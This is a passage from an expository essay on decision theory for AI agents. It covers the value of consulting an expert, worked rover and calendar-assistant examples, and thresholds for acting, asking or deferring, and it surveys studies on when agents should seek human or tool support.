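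This reply treats incomparability as a reason to consult the user, who is the expert on what matters. It works well for rare and important choices such as the train line, but less well for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a day. The user cannot look at a list of options each time, and deciding when to show the list again requires comparing the user's attention with what is at stake. For these decisions the agent needs at least rough weights. If the user has definite preferences that the agent doesn't know, the agent can assign probabilities to the possible weights and treat them as one more uncertainty. If the user has no settled preference, no probability over weights describes the situation correctly, and the safest course is to require the agent to ask before making such choices.

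## How much an expert's answer is worth

Once the user's objectives are in one utility function, the agent can calculate the value of consulting an expert. This value is the expected gain in utility from acting after the expert's answer instead of before it, not counting any utility lost by asking. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

To find it, the agent goes through each reply the expert might give. It works out what it would believe after that reply and which action would then be best. It averages the expected utilities of those best actions, weighted by the probabilities of the replies, and subtracts the expected utility of the best action available now:

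value of consulting = sum over replies r of [P(r) × max EU(x | r)] − max EU(x)

P(r) is the probability of reply r, EU(x | r) is the expected utility of action x after that reply, and "max" means the highest value among the possible actions. In the simple rule for questions with one right answer, this difference is (a − p)L. The general formula also covers mistakes of different sizes and replies that the agent weighs against its own evidence.

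### A rover with two objectives

Paterson and Fehling's rover chose its route by travel time alone. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the user also cares about safety. The rover can cross a field of rocks or detour around it, and the agent believes the rocks are small with probability 0.6. Crossing takes 2 hours if they are small. If they are large, it takes 6 hours and damages the rover. The detour takes 8 hours and is safe.

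The time utility is 1 − hours/20. The safety utility is 1 if the rover arrives undamaged and 0 otherwise. The user's preferences are additive, with weights of 0.4 for time and 0.6 for safety, so crossing small rocks has a utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96. The other outcomes work the same way:

| Action | Small rocks | Large rocks | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.688 |
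| Detour | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If it acts alone, the agent detours, even though it estimates that the rocks are probably small. Skipping the detour might save 6 hours, which are worth 0.12, but damage would leave the user 0.56 worse off than the detour would.

Now suppose the agent can send a photograph to an expert who identifies the rocks correctly 90% of the time, whatever their size. The expert will reply "small" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The probability that the rocks are small and the expert replies "small" is 0.54, so after this reply the agent should believe they are small with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. After the other reply, the probability that they are small is 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14.

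| Reply | Probability | Chance of small rocks | EU of crossing | EU of detour | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0.58 | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.84 | Cross |
| "Large" | 0.42 | 0.143 | 0.377 | 0.84 | Detour |

The expected utility with the expert's help is 0.58 × 0.913 + 0.42 × 0.84 = 0.8824. The agent could get 0.84 alone, so consulting is worth 0.0424.

Each hour of delay lowers utility by 0.4/20 = 0.02, so the user should be willing to wait up to 0.0424/0.02 = 2.12 hours, or about 127 minutes, for the answer. The signal's round trip takes 10 to 45 minutes, which leaves mission control 82 to 117 minutes, on average, to study the photograph before asking stops being worthwhile.

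### The limit set by a perfect expert

A perfect expert always identifies the true state, so the agent would cross when the rocks are small and detour when they are large, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.912. This expert's answer is therefore worth 0.072, or 3.6 hours of delay.

No other source of information about the rocks can be worth more. After any reply, the agent has to choose one action for all the states that are still possible. With perfect information it could choose the best action for each of those states separately, which is at least as good. In symbols, with u(x, s) for the utility of action x in state s:

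max over x of [sum over s of P(s | r) u(x, s)] ≤ sum over s of P(s | r) [max over x of u(x, s)]

If we average both sides over the replies, the left side becomes the expected utility with the actual expert, and the right side becomes that with a perfect expert.

The limit is useful because the agent can calculate it without knowing anything about the expert. If mission control would take 4 hours to reply, the rover should not ask, however good the experts there are. The rover needs to estimate their accuracy only if the delay is under 3.6 hours.

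In a 1966 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard calls this perfect expert a clairvoyant and calculates what the clairvoyant's help is worth to a company bidding on a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without help, the company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that profit, but learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96.

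The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. A company that knows the rival bid can either win the contract by bidding just below it or stay out. Knowing its own cost gives it much less control. Howard concludes that the company should not hire cost accountants or production experts to reduce its uncertainty about cost unless they charge considerably less than 1/96.

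Learning both numbers would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains combined. The difference can be much larger. An agent that needs a user name from one person and a password from another gains nothing from either answer alone, so if it values each question separately, it will never ask. In other cases the second answer adds little because both experts know the same things. So the agent has to value combinations of questions, or value each question in light of the answers it already has.

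### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

If an answer costs nothing, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and may ignore the answer can't expect to lose by hearing it. To prove this, let x₀ be the action the agent would take without asking. After any reply r, x₀ is still available, so the best action is at least as good:

max EU(x | r) ≥ EU(x₀ | r)

When both sides are averaged over the replies, the left side becomes the expected utility of acting after the answer. The right side becomes EU(x₀), because the agent's updated beliefs average out to its original belief. In the rover example, 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.6, the original probability of small rocks. The value of consulting is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever some possible reply would make x₀ worse than another action.

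Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected earlier version that Hosiasson published in 1931. Ramsey (1990) also proves the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published long after his death. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that the theorem matters less than the definition behind it, which measures evidence by the choices it leads to. Hosiasson's version also covers comparisons between sources. A source that reveals everything another does and more, at the same cost, is worth at least as much.

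The theorem is about averages, but a particular answer can still do harm. The rover's expert correctly replies "small" 54% of the time, and each time the user gains 0.12. The expert wrongly replies "small" 4% of the time, and the user loses 0.56 because the rover crosses large rocks. In the remaining 42% of cases, the agent detours, as it would have without asking. The average is 0.54 × 0.12 − 0.04 × 0.56 = 0.0424, as before.

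A true answer can lead to a worse result. In an example from Pettigrew, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in has a utility of 8, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Someone who knows nothing more stays in, because going out averages 7. Someone who learns that it is not raining goes out, because going out now averages 10, but gets 6 instead of 8 if it is windy. Learning whether it is raining still raises expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

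In a second article (1967) in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard calculates that when the bidding company learns its own cost, its profit stays the same with probability 19/32 and falls with probability 7/32, although the average effect is positive. A designer who reviews an agent's past consultations should therefore expect many to have been useless and some harmful, even if the agent asked exactly when it should have.

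### How an answer can make things worse

The proof assumes that the agent knows how reliable the expert is. Suppose the rover's agent believes the expert is right 90% of the time and crosses whenever the reply is "small". If the expert's real accuracy is a, the user's expected utility is 0.616 + 0.296a. When a is less than about 0.757, the user would be better off if the agent acted alone, which gives 0.84. For example, an expert who is right only 60% of the time gives an expected utility of 0.794.

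An agent that knew the expert was right only 60% of the time would detour after either reply and lose nothing. An agent can also lose by underestimating the expert. If it wrongly believes that an expert who is right 90% of the time is right only 70% of the time, it will consider the answer worthless and give up a gain of 0.0424. An expert who is wrong 90% of the time is worth as much as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the agent knows to reverse the reply. These calculations are the same whether the estimate of accuracy comes from a designer, past cases or a language model.

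Agents can also go wrong by taking a reply too literally. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The listener can then take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. A listener who only rules out the unmentioned colour gives teal a probability of one half after either reply, so they always take the bet and lose 1/3 on average. A listener who knows how the owner chooses what to say realizes that "teal or ochre" means ochre, so they bet only after "rose or teal" and gain 1/3 on average. An agent should likewise update on how probable the expert's reply was in each possible state.

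The proof also assumes that the agent can ignore the expert's answer, and a duty to obey removes that freedom. Suppose the user gives time a weight of 0.1 and safety a weight of 0.9. After the expert replies "small", there is still a 7% chance of large rocks. That is too high for this user, so an agent that is free to choose will detour whatever the expert replies. If the agent must cross whenever the expert replies "small", consulting lowers expected utility by about 0.019, even when asking is free.

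Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the human's preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows each order literally. But they also find that the robot performs worse when its model leaves out something the human cares about or is wrong about how rational the human is. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. That seems right for a user's orders, since the user may also want obedience as protection against the agent's mistakes, but there is less reason to make the agent obey an outside expert's opinion about rocks.

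Asking can itself change the situation. An agent planning a surprise party can't ask the guest of honour which evening is free without spoiling the surprise. Good's proof compares the same actions in the same states with and without the answer, so the agent has to include any such effects in the expected utility of asking. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions.

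The theorem can also fail for people who do not maximize expected utility. Pettigrew discusses two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In both, the chooser holds one of 100 lottery tickets. In the first choice, one option pays £1 million on every ticket. The other pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. In the second choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option, and the payoffs on the other tickets stay the same. Allais claimed that many people take the certain £1 million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second.

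Suppose these people could learn, before choosing, whether their ticket is among the first 89. If it is not, the two choices become identical, so whatever they then prefer contradicts one of their original preferences. In the choice where that happens, they would rather not find out. An agent that maximizes expected utility for such a user might therefore seek information that the user would pay to avoid. If the user decides on reflection that the preferences are mistaken, the agent can still seek the information, but if the user stands by them, the agent is wrong about what the user wants.

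### When objectives conflict closely

The weights on the objectives affect the value of an answer as much as the expert's accuracy does. The following table varies the weight on time, with the rest of the weight on safety, and keeps the rover's situation and the 90% expert the same.

| Weight on time | Best action alone | Value of consulting | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detour | 0 | None |
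| 0.2 | Detour | 0.001 | 7 minutes |
| 0.4 | Detour | 0.042 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.645 | Tie | 0.093 | 2.9 hours |
| 0.8 | Cross | 0.029 | 43 minutes |
| 0.9 | Cross | 0 | None |

The answer is worth nothing when the weight on time is below about 0.19, because the agent detours even if the expert replies "small". It is also worth nothing above about 0.87, because the agent crosses even if the expert replies "large". The value is highest near 0.645, where crossing and detouring have the same expected utility. The delay peaks at the same point. The delay column is better for comparing users, because a unit of utility means something different under each set of weights.

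When the two actions have similar expected utility, each is much better than the other in one of the possible states, and these advantages roughly cancel out given the agent's belief about the state. Either reply is then enough to decide the choice, usually in favor of the right action. When one action has much higher expected utility, most replies don't change the choice. A reply that does change it brings a smaller gain, because the new action still has a large risk of being wrong.

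*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that this pattern holds under quite general conditions. Measured in utility, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the available options, and less as their preference for one of them grows stronger, whatever their utility function or wealth. But indifference doesn't guarantee that information has value. If two routes are equally good in every possible state, no answer can help the agent choose between them.

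A user who cares strongly about safety may need a better expert, and asking the same one more often will not help. If the user puts a weight of 0.1 on time, an expert's answer is worth something only when the expert is right more than about 95% of the time. The 90% expert is therefore worthless to this user, while a perfect expert would be worth a delay of 3.6 hours.

An agent that asks about whatever it is least sure of will often ask the wrong questions, because an expert's answer can be worth more when the agent is less uncertain. With the original weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the agent is most uncertain about the rocks when they are equally likely to be small or large, and the 90% expert's answer is then worth only 0.026. The answer is worth 0.079, about three times as much, when the agent is already 82% sure that the rocks are small, because the two actions then have the same expected utility.

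Some uncertainty can't affect the choice. Suppose the detour is equally likely to take 7 or 9 hours, and an expert could say which. The detour's utility would be 0.86 or 0.82, both well above the 0.688 from crossing, so the expert's answer would improve the agent's estimate of its arrival time but not its choice of route. In his 1966 article, Howard raised the same objection to using Claude Shannon's theory of information, which was developed for communication, to analyze decisions. By Shannon's measure, two equally probable events carry the same amount of information, even if one is losing everything in the stock market and the other is having whale steak for supper.

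### Subtracting the cost of asking

In the rover example, the agent could calculate the value of the answer first and then subtract the utility lost to the delay. This works because every hour lowers utility by 0.02, whichever route the rover then takes and whether or not it arrives safely. The agent does not have to know this loss in advance. Pettigrew points out that it may differ between states of the world, as long as the agent subtracts it in each state and then averages.

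The shortcut fails when the loss from asking depends on what happens next. Suppose the rover's time utility is 0 if it arrives after 9 hours, and mission control needs 1.5 hours to answer. Subtracting 1.5 × 0.02 from 0.8824 gives 0.8524, which is more than the 0.84 from acting alone, so the agent would ask. But if the reply is "large", the detour takes 9.5 hours including the wait, and its utility is only 0.6. When the agent adds the delay to each outcome before calculating its utility, the expected utility of consulting is 0.764. This is below 0.84, so the agent should detour immediately.

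Interactions between objectives have the same effect. If the user's utility were time utility multiplied by safety utility, an hour's delay would lower it by 0.05 if the rover arrived safely and by nothing if it was damaged. The utility lost by asking would then depend on the route and the rocks. Fees can also cause this problem, because a user who is short of money loses more utility from paying $100 after an expensive mistake than after a success.

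In all these cases the agent should include the delay, the fee and any other burden of consulting in the utility of each possible outcome. It then finds the best action after each possible reply and compares the expected utility of consulting with that of acting now. Simple subtraction is a special case of this calculation, and it is safe when the burden enters the utility function additively and linearly over the relevant range.

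The agent can account for what it could have done instead of asking by comparing its options, which is how Pettigrew treats lost opportunities. If the rover could collect a rock sample while the signal travels, or wait for a satellite image instead, each of these is another option with its own expected utility. If the agent also subtracted these lost opportunities from the value of consulting, it would count them twice.

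### Handing over the decision or using the answer as evidence

Many systems either make a decision themselves or hand it to a human, a method called learning to defer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information this can waste. In its example, a case belongs to one of four classes, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The program has one fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the expert has the other, perhaps from talking to the patient.

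The program and the expert can each narrow the answer to two classes, and each is right half the time. The result is right only half the time whatever rule the program uses to hand cases over. By the simple rule, the expert is worthless, since the expert's accuracy minus the program's (a − p) is 0. If the expert instead tells the program the fact it is missing, the program is right every time.

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative Learning to Ask. It uses one model that decides without the expert and a second that takes the expert's input as additional evidence. This input can be a verdict, a degree of confidence, a test result or a written report. Handing over the decision is the special case in which the second model outputs the expert's verdict unchanged.

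The designer sets a budget, the largest share of cases on which the program may ask. Pugnana and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of models, the best policy is to ask when

expected loss without the expert − expected loss with the expert's input > τ

where the threshold τ is the lowest value, zero or above, that keeps the program within its budget. The left side is the value of consulting on that case. The program therefore asks about the cases where it expects to gain most, and τ plays the same part as the consultation cost c. Learning to Ask estimates the effect of the expert's input from past cases, so designers don't have to supply the probability of each possible reply, as they did for Paterson and Fehling's associate.

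The researchers tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was free of all four. Learning to Ask did no better than handing cases over when it received only a simulated expert's verdict of healthy or not. It was up to about 5% more accurate than handing over when it received the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition, with the largest gain when it consulted the expert on 90% of the images.

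Richer answers were worth more, which supports the theory. But the proportions combined the opinions of several physicians, while the verdict imitated a single reading, so part of the gain may come from consulting more people. The program also had to ask about at least 95% of the images to outperform both the expert and the unaided model, so it would save the physicians very little work.

The training method also affected performance. In one version, the researchers first trained the model with expert input, without penalizing it for asking, and then trained the rest of the system around it. This version came to depend on the expert and did poorly when it could ask about only a few cases. Penalizing each question during training raised its accuracy by as much as 16% when it could ask about one image in ten. A second version, in which the researchers trained all the parts together, mostly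 avoided the problem.

Using the answer as evidence is better in theory, because an agent that combines evidence correctly can always choose to adopt the expert's verdict. In practice, the expert may know things that are hard to put into an answer, or may combine the evidence better than the agent. A radiologist who takes over a case can look at the scan, read the program's finding and talk to the patient. When the expert has access to everything the agent knows, the agent may have little to add.

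### Learning how reliable the agent and the human are

These calculations need estimates of reliability, which a new agent may not have. Suppose the rover's agent thinks the expert is equally likely to be right 95% or 55% of the time. For a single question, only the average of 75% matters, and that is slightly too low for the answer to be worth anything. An agent that considers one question at a time will therefore never ask, and never learn which kind of expert it has. But if it expects to face the same choice hundreds of times, a few trial questions could reveal that the expert is right 95% of the time, which would make each later answer worth 0.057. Early questions can therefore be worthwhile even when their answers don't improve the immediate decision.

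Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, built agents that learn in this way how much help they need. For each action, the agent chooses one of four levels of autonomy. It can leave the action to a human, ask for approval first, act while a human watches and can take over, or act with no human involved. It plans to reach its goal with the smallest total penalty, where both its own actions and human help add to the total.

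To make this plan, the agent has to predict what the human will do. It estimates how likely the human is to approve, refuse or take over in each situation, and where the human will leave it after taking over. It updates these estimates as it works. If the agent expects a refusal, asking for approval has a lower expected utility, because the agent would incur the penalty for asking and remain in the same state.

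The agent also has to try levels of autonomy it has not used before, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues require it to get a human's permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid. It is more likely to try a neighbouring level when it expects that level to have high utility. They prove that such an agent will eventually find the level with the highest expected utility for every situation, provided it keeps meeting every situation, the human responds consistently, and the human will permit each step on the way to that level. The proof treats learning as complete when the expected value of information from one more human response is zero, because the response could no longer change the agent's choice of level.

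In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross streets and open doors on a campus. Door colours meant different things in different buildings, and the robot had to learn the meanings from human feedback. In the first run it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By run 150 it no longer asked for approval, left 12.5% of its actions to the human and did the rest unsupervised. By then, after about 275 human responses, it was choosing the most efficient level of human involvement in nearly all the situations it could still reach. When the deliveries varied from run to run, it needed about 375 responses and 450 runs to do as well across the whole campus. A simulated car learning to pass an obstacle in its lane chose the most efficient level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses.

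These are modest amounts of human effort, and all the responses came from help the agents needed anyway. But the humans were simulated too, and they behaved as the proof assumes. Real supervisors change their minds as they see how a robot performs. Basich and colleagues argue that the robot will still learn the right level once the supervisor's responses settle, as long as the robot's abilities stay the same.

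A harder problem arises when the agent can't perceive what the human is responding to. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If a supervisor correctly approves only the push doors, the answers will seem random to the robot, and it will keep relying on the human at doors it could have opened itself.

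The competence of these agents also differs from the reliability that the rover's agent needed to know. Basich and colleagues define competence as the lowest-cost level of autonomy given how the human actually responds, and they say explicitly that it does not measure the agent's underlying ability. A supervisor who underestimates a capable robot will therefore keep its competence low. The agent learns how often the human approves, but not how often the human is right to approve. It cannot distinguish a supervisor who carelessly approves everything from one whose approval is well founded unless it compares the human's answers with what happened afterwards.

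## Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

An agent that often makes the same kind of choice doesn't have to compare expected utilities from scratch each time. If only one probability changes from case to case, the agent's designer can work out in advance the threshold at which the best option changes. The agent then only has to check which side of the threshold the probability is on.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked this way alongside Microsoft Outlook. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or act by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment for the user to check. The human expert in this case is the user.

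### The threshold between acting and doing nothing

Suppose for now that LookOut can't ask. There are four possible outcomes, since it can act or do nothing and the user may or may not want the service. With invented utilities, they are:

| | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

Doing nothing when the user wants help still has some utility, because the user can open the calendar by hand. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

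EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. To find where they cross, let F be the utility lost by a false alarm, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Let M be the utility lost by missing a chance to help, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). The two expected utilities are equal when pM = (1 − p)F, so the threshold is

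p* = F / (F + M)

In the example, F is 1 and M is 0.7, so the agent should act when p is above 1/1.7, or about 0.59. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed chance to help, the agent should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

### Asking as a third option

Asking adds two more utilities. Suppose it scores 0.8 if the user wants the service and 0.7 if not. These numbers include what happens after the question. A user who wants the service says yes and gets it, which is worth 1, minus 0.2 for having to answer. A user who doesn't want it says no and is left alone, which is also worth 1, minus 0.3 for the needless interruption. The three lines are now:

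EU(nothing) = 1 − 0.7p

EU(ask) = 0.7 + 0.1p

EU(act) = p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.3 = 0.8p, or p = 0.375. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 = 0.9p, or p ≈ 0.78. So the agent should do nothing below 0.375, ask between the two thresholds and act above 0.78.

| p | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.20 | Do nothing |
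| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Act |

The value of consulting gives the same thresholds. Below 0.59 the agent would otherwise do nothing, so a truthful answer is worth 0.7p. Above 0.59 it would otherwise act, so the answer is worth 1 − p. Consulting lowers expected utility by 0.2p + 0.3(1 − p), and the answer is worth more than this only when p is between 0.375 and 0.78. The advantage of asking is greatest at 0.59, where it is about 0.17. If both utilities of asking were lower by more than this amount, the agent should never ask, however unsure it was.

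An outside expert may be wrong, which narrows the range in which asking is best. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, the agent follows the expert's answer, and consulting reduces utility by the same amounts as before. The utility of asking falls to 0.73 when the user wants the service and 0.6 when not, so the agent should ask only if the probability that the user wants it is between about 0.48 and 0.69. Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) trace this method to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and show how the two thresholds depend on the test's accuracy.

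Tang and colleagues extend Horvitz's analysis to any number of options whose expected utilities are straight lines in p. The option with the highest line at a given probability is best there, and some options may never be best. They also warn that a fixed threshold can fail if something besides p changes from case to case. Two users may be equally likely to want help with a letter, but if the agent has a good draft for one and a poor draft for the other, it should require a lower probability before offering the good one.

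### How concentration and hurry move the thresholds

Horvitz points out that the utilities depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the agent should need a higher probability before it acts. A larger screen lowers that threshold because the window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because the user loses more if the agent fails to help.

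The situation can also affect how annoying a question is. The table compares the earlier example with three situations that change its utilities, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Changed utilities | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 0.375 | 0.78 |
| Deep concentration | Unwanted action −0.5, unwanted question 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Hurry | Doing nothing when help is wanted 0 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
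| Hurry, with no time for questions | As above, and asking when help is wanted 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Hurry alone lowers the agent's threshold for asking but not for acting, because the choice between asking and acting doesn't depend on the utility of doing nothing. The threshold for acting falls only when hurry also makes the question more of a burden.

Doctors' thresholds move in a similar way. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors considered imaginary cases of patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. When no test was available, the doctors' choices implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient if the probability of tuberculosis was above about 80%. For an unstable patient, who could die while the doctors waited, the threshold was 3.4%.

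### Letting users set utilities or thresholds

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own, from which the program would calculate new thresholds. They could also directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. This is easier, but Horvitz notes that any threshold implies something about the underlying utilities.

Asking professionals for a threshold and calculating one from the harms involved can give very different answers. De Rooij and colleagues report that 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5% for treating tuberculosis when asked directly. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. In a study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25% and the calculated thresholds ranged from 2.0% to 5.9%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse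 about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. If they would still endorse that difference on reflection, the utility function should include it. But they may also have misjudged how the harms combine into a threshold. A designer could obtain both thresholds and show the user any large difference before choosing one.

Even the right thresholds help little if the probabilities are wrong. Horvitz first trained LookOut's classifier on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. If only one in ten of a user's messages called for it, a message the classifier scored at 80% would have only about a 31% chance of doing so. The agent would act because 80% is above the upper threshold of 0.78, but it should do nothing because 31% is below the lower threshold of 0.375. LookOut could correct this over time because it kept learning from what the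 user did.

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that a threshold calculated from the penalties for false alarms and missed help could do worse than a fixed one. They tested an agent that offers help with coding, writing and daily tasks, using uncalibrated probabilities. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the agent offered help in 92% of the moments when the user wanted it, and 28% of its offers were false alarms. With the calculated threshold, it offered help in only 39% of those moments, and 40% of its offers were false alarms.

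### Limiting missed help instead of pricing questions

LookOut requires a value for the utility lost by asking a question. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) avoids setting this value by having the agent ask as rarely as possible, subject to a limit on how often it acts alone when asking would have helped.

The agent drafts an answer, then either keeps it or seeks support from a person, a software tool or another source of evidence and answers again. Support helps if the new answer is materially better, for example by correcting a wrong diagnosis. Let v be the probability that support will help, given what the agent knows. Kiyani and colleagues call v the value of support, although it does not measure the gain in utility. Among cases where support would help, the missed-support rate is the share in which the agent acts alone. The user or designer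 chooses the highest acceptable rate, m.

The best policy is to ask whenever v is above a threshold. Every request counts the same, but a request with v = 0.8 is twice as likely to catch a helpful case as one with v = 0.4. The agent therefore needs the fewest requests if it takes cases in order from the highest v down until it has caught a share 1 − m of the helpful cases.

To prove this, let t be the threshold at which the policy catches exactly that share. Let a* be 1 in the cases where this policy asks and 0 elsewhere, and let a be the same for any other policy that meets the limit. Where v is above t, a* is 1, so a − a* can't be positive. Where v is below t, a* is 0, so a − a* can't be negative. Either way,

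(a − a*)(v − t) ≤ 0

Averaging this over all cases shows that the average of (a − a*)v is at most t times the average of a − a*. The first average can't be negative, because the other policy catches at least as many helpful cases. So if t is positive, the average of a − a* can't be negative either, and the other policy must ask at least as often. If many cases have v exactly equal to t, the agent asks at random in just enough of them to meet the limit.

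For example, suppose an agent faces 100 cases a week, and v is 0.8 in 20 of them, 0.3 in 30 and 0.1 in 50. Support would help in 16 + 9 + 5 = 30 cases on average. If the limit on missed support is 20%, the agent must catch 24 of these. It can catch 16 by asking in all 20 cases where v is 0.8, and the other 8 by asking in about 27 of the cases where v is 0.3. This takes about 47 requests, compared with 80 if the agent asked at random. If the limit is 10%, the agent must catch 27 cases, which takes about 70 requests, so catching 3 more cases takes about 23 more requests.

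### Learning the threshold from partial feedback

In practice the agent doesn't know v. It has a score between 0 and 1 that is meant to track v, and it has to learn where to put the threshold. It can only find out whether support helps by asking, because otherwise it has no second answer to compare with its own.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm always asks when the score is at or above the current threshold. Below the threshold, it asks at random with a small probability μ. It changes the threshold only when it has asked and support has helped:

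- If the score was at or above the threshold, the threshold rises by ηm, where η is a step size chosen by the designer.
- If the score was below the threshold and the agent asked at random, the threshold falls by η(1 − μ − m)/μ.

With m = 0.2, μ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.002 or falls by 0.07. The fall is much larger because the agent asks in only one in ten cases below the threshold, so each helpful case it finds there represents about ten. The rises and falls balance when the agent misses a share m of the helpful cases.

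Without the random questions, the agent would never find a case below the threshold where asking helps. Every update would raise the threshold, until the agent stopped asking and had no way to discover its mistake. The same problem affects agents that assign a penalty to asking. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with it differently, by having the agent assume that it is less reliable than the evidence so far suggests. The agent therefore asks more often at first and learns from the answers.

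Kiyani and colleagues prove that, after N helpful cases, the share missed is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

m + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN)

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases and any score, though a poor score makes the agent ask more often. It becomes useful only after many cases. At 95% confidence, with μ = 0.1 and η = 0.05 (values the researchers used in several experiments), the extra terms add up to about 0.69 after 1,000 helpful cases and 0.06 after 100,000. In the experiments, the missed-support rate settled near its target much sooner than guaranteed.

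The simplest version of the score is the language model's own estimate of whether support would improve its answer. Two other versions can improve as the agent works. One learns to predict from the text of each case whether support will help, and the other starts with the model's estimate and learns to correct it.

### Results on four tasks

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with the language models Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were to diagnose patients, answer questions about tables, plan household chores for a robot and solve competition math problems. Support consisted of further medical findings, database queries, details about the home, and hints from a stronger language model, which stood in for a human math expert.

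The researchers first let each model decide when to seek support. The results for Gemini-2.5-Flash are below. The last column shows what the model would have missed if it had asked just as often, but at random.

| Task | Support would help | Model asked | Helpful cases missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Questions about tables | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
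| Household plans | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Math | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

On diagnosis, the model's choices about when to ask were no better than chance. On math, it asked about nearly two-thirds of the problems even though support would have corrected its answer on only 4.2% of them.

The researchers then set the algorithm's limit to each model's own missed-support rate and compared how many requests the algorithm and the model made. The score learned from the text led to fewer requests than letting the model decide in all 12 combinations of task and model, and the combined score did so in 11. The model's own estimate was unreliable and in some combinations led to more requests.

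The algorithm requested support less often while missing the same share of cases where support would have helped, but that share was often high. On diagnosis, Gemini-2.5-Flash still missed about half of these cases. A stricter limit on missed cases would require more requests, and these comparisons don't show how many.

### A price or a tolerated error rate

It can be hard to set a penalty for asking when questions and mistakes are measured in different units, such as a radiologist's minutes and a patient's health. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give this as a reason to limit the error rate instead. They study programs that may decline to classify an input, and prove that penalizing each refusal and limiting the error rate on the inputs the program does classify lead to the same kind of threshold rule.

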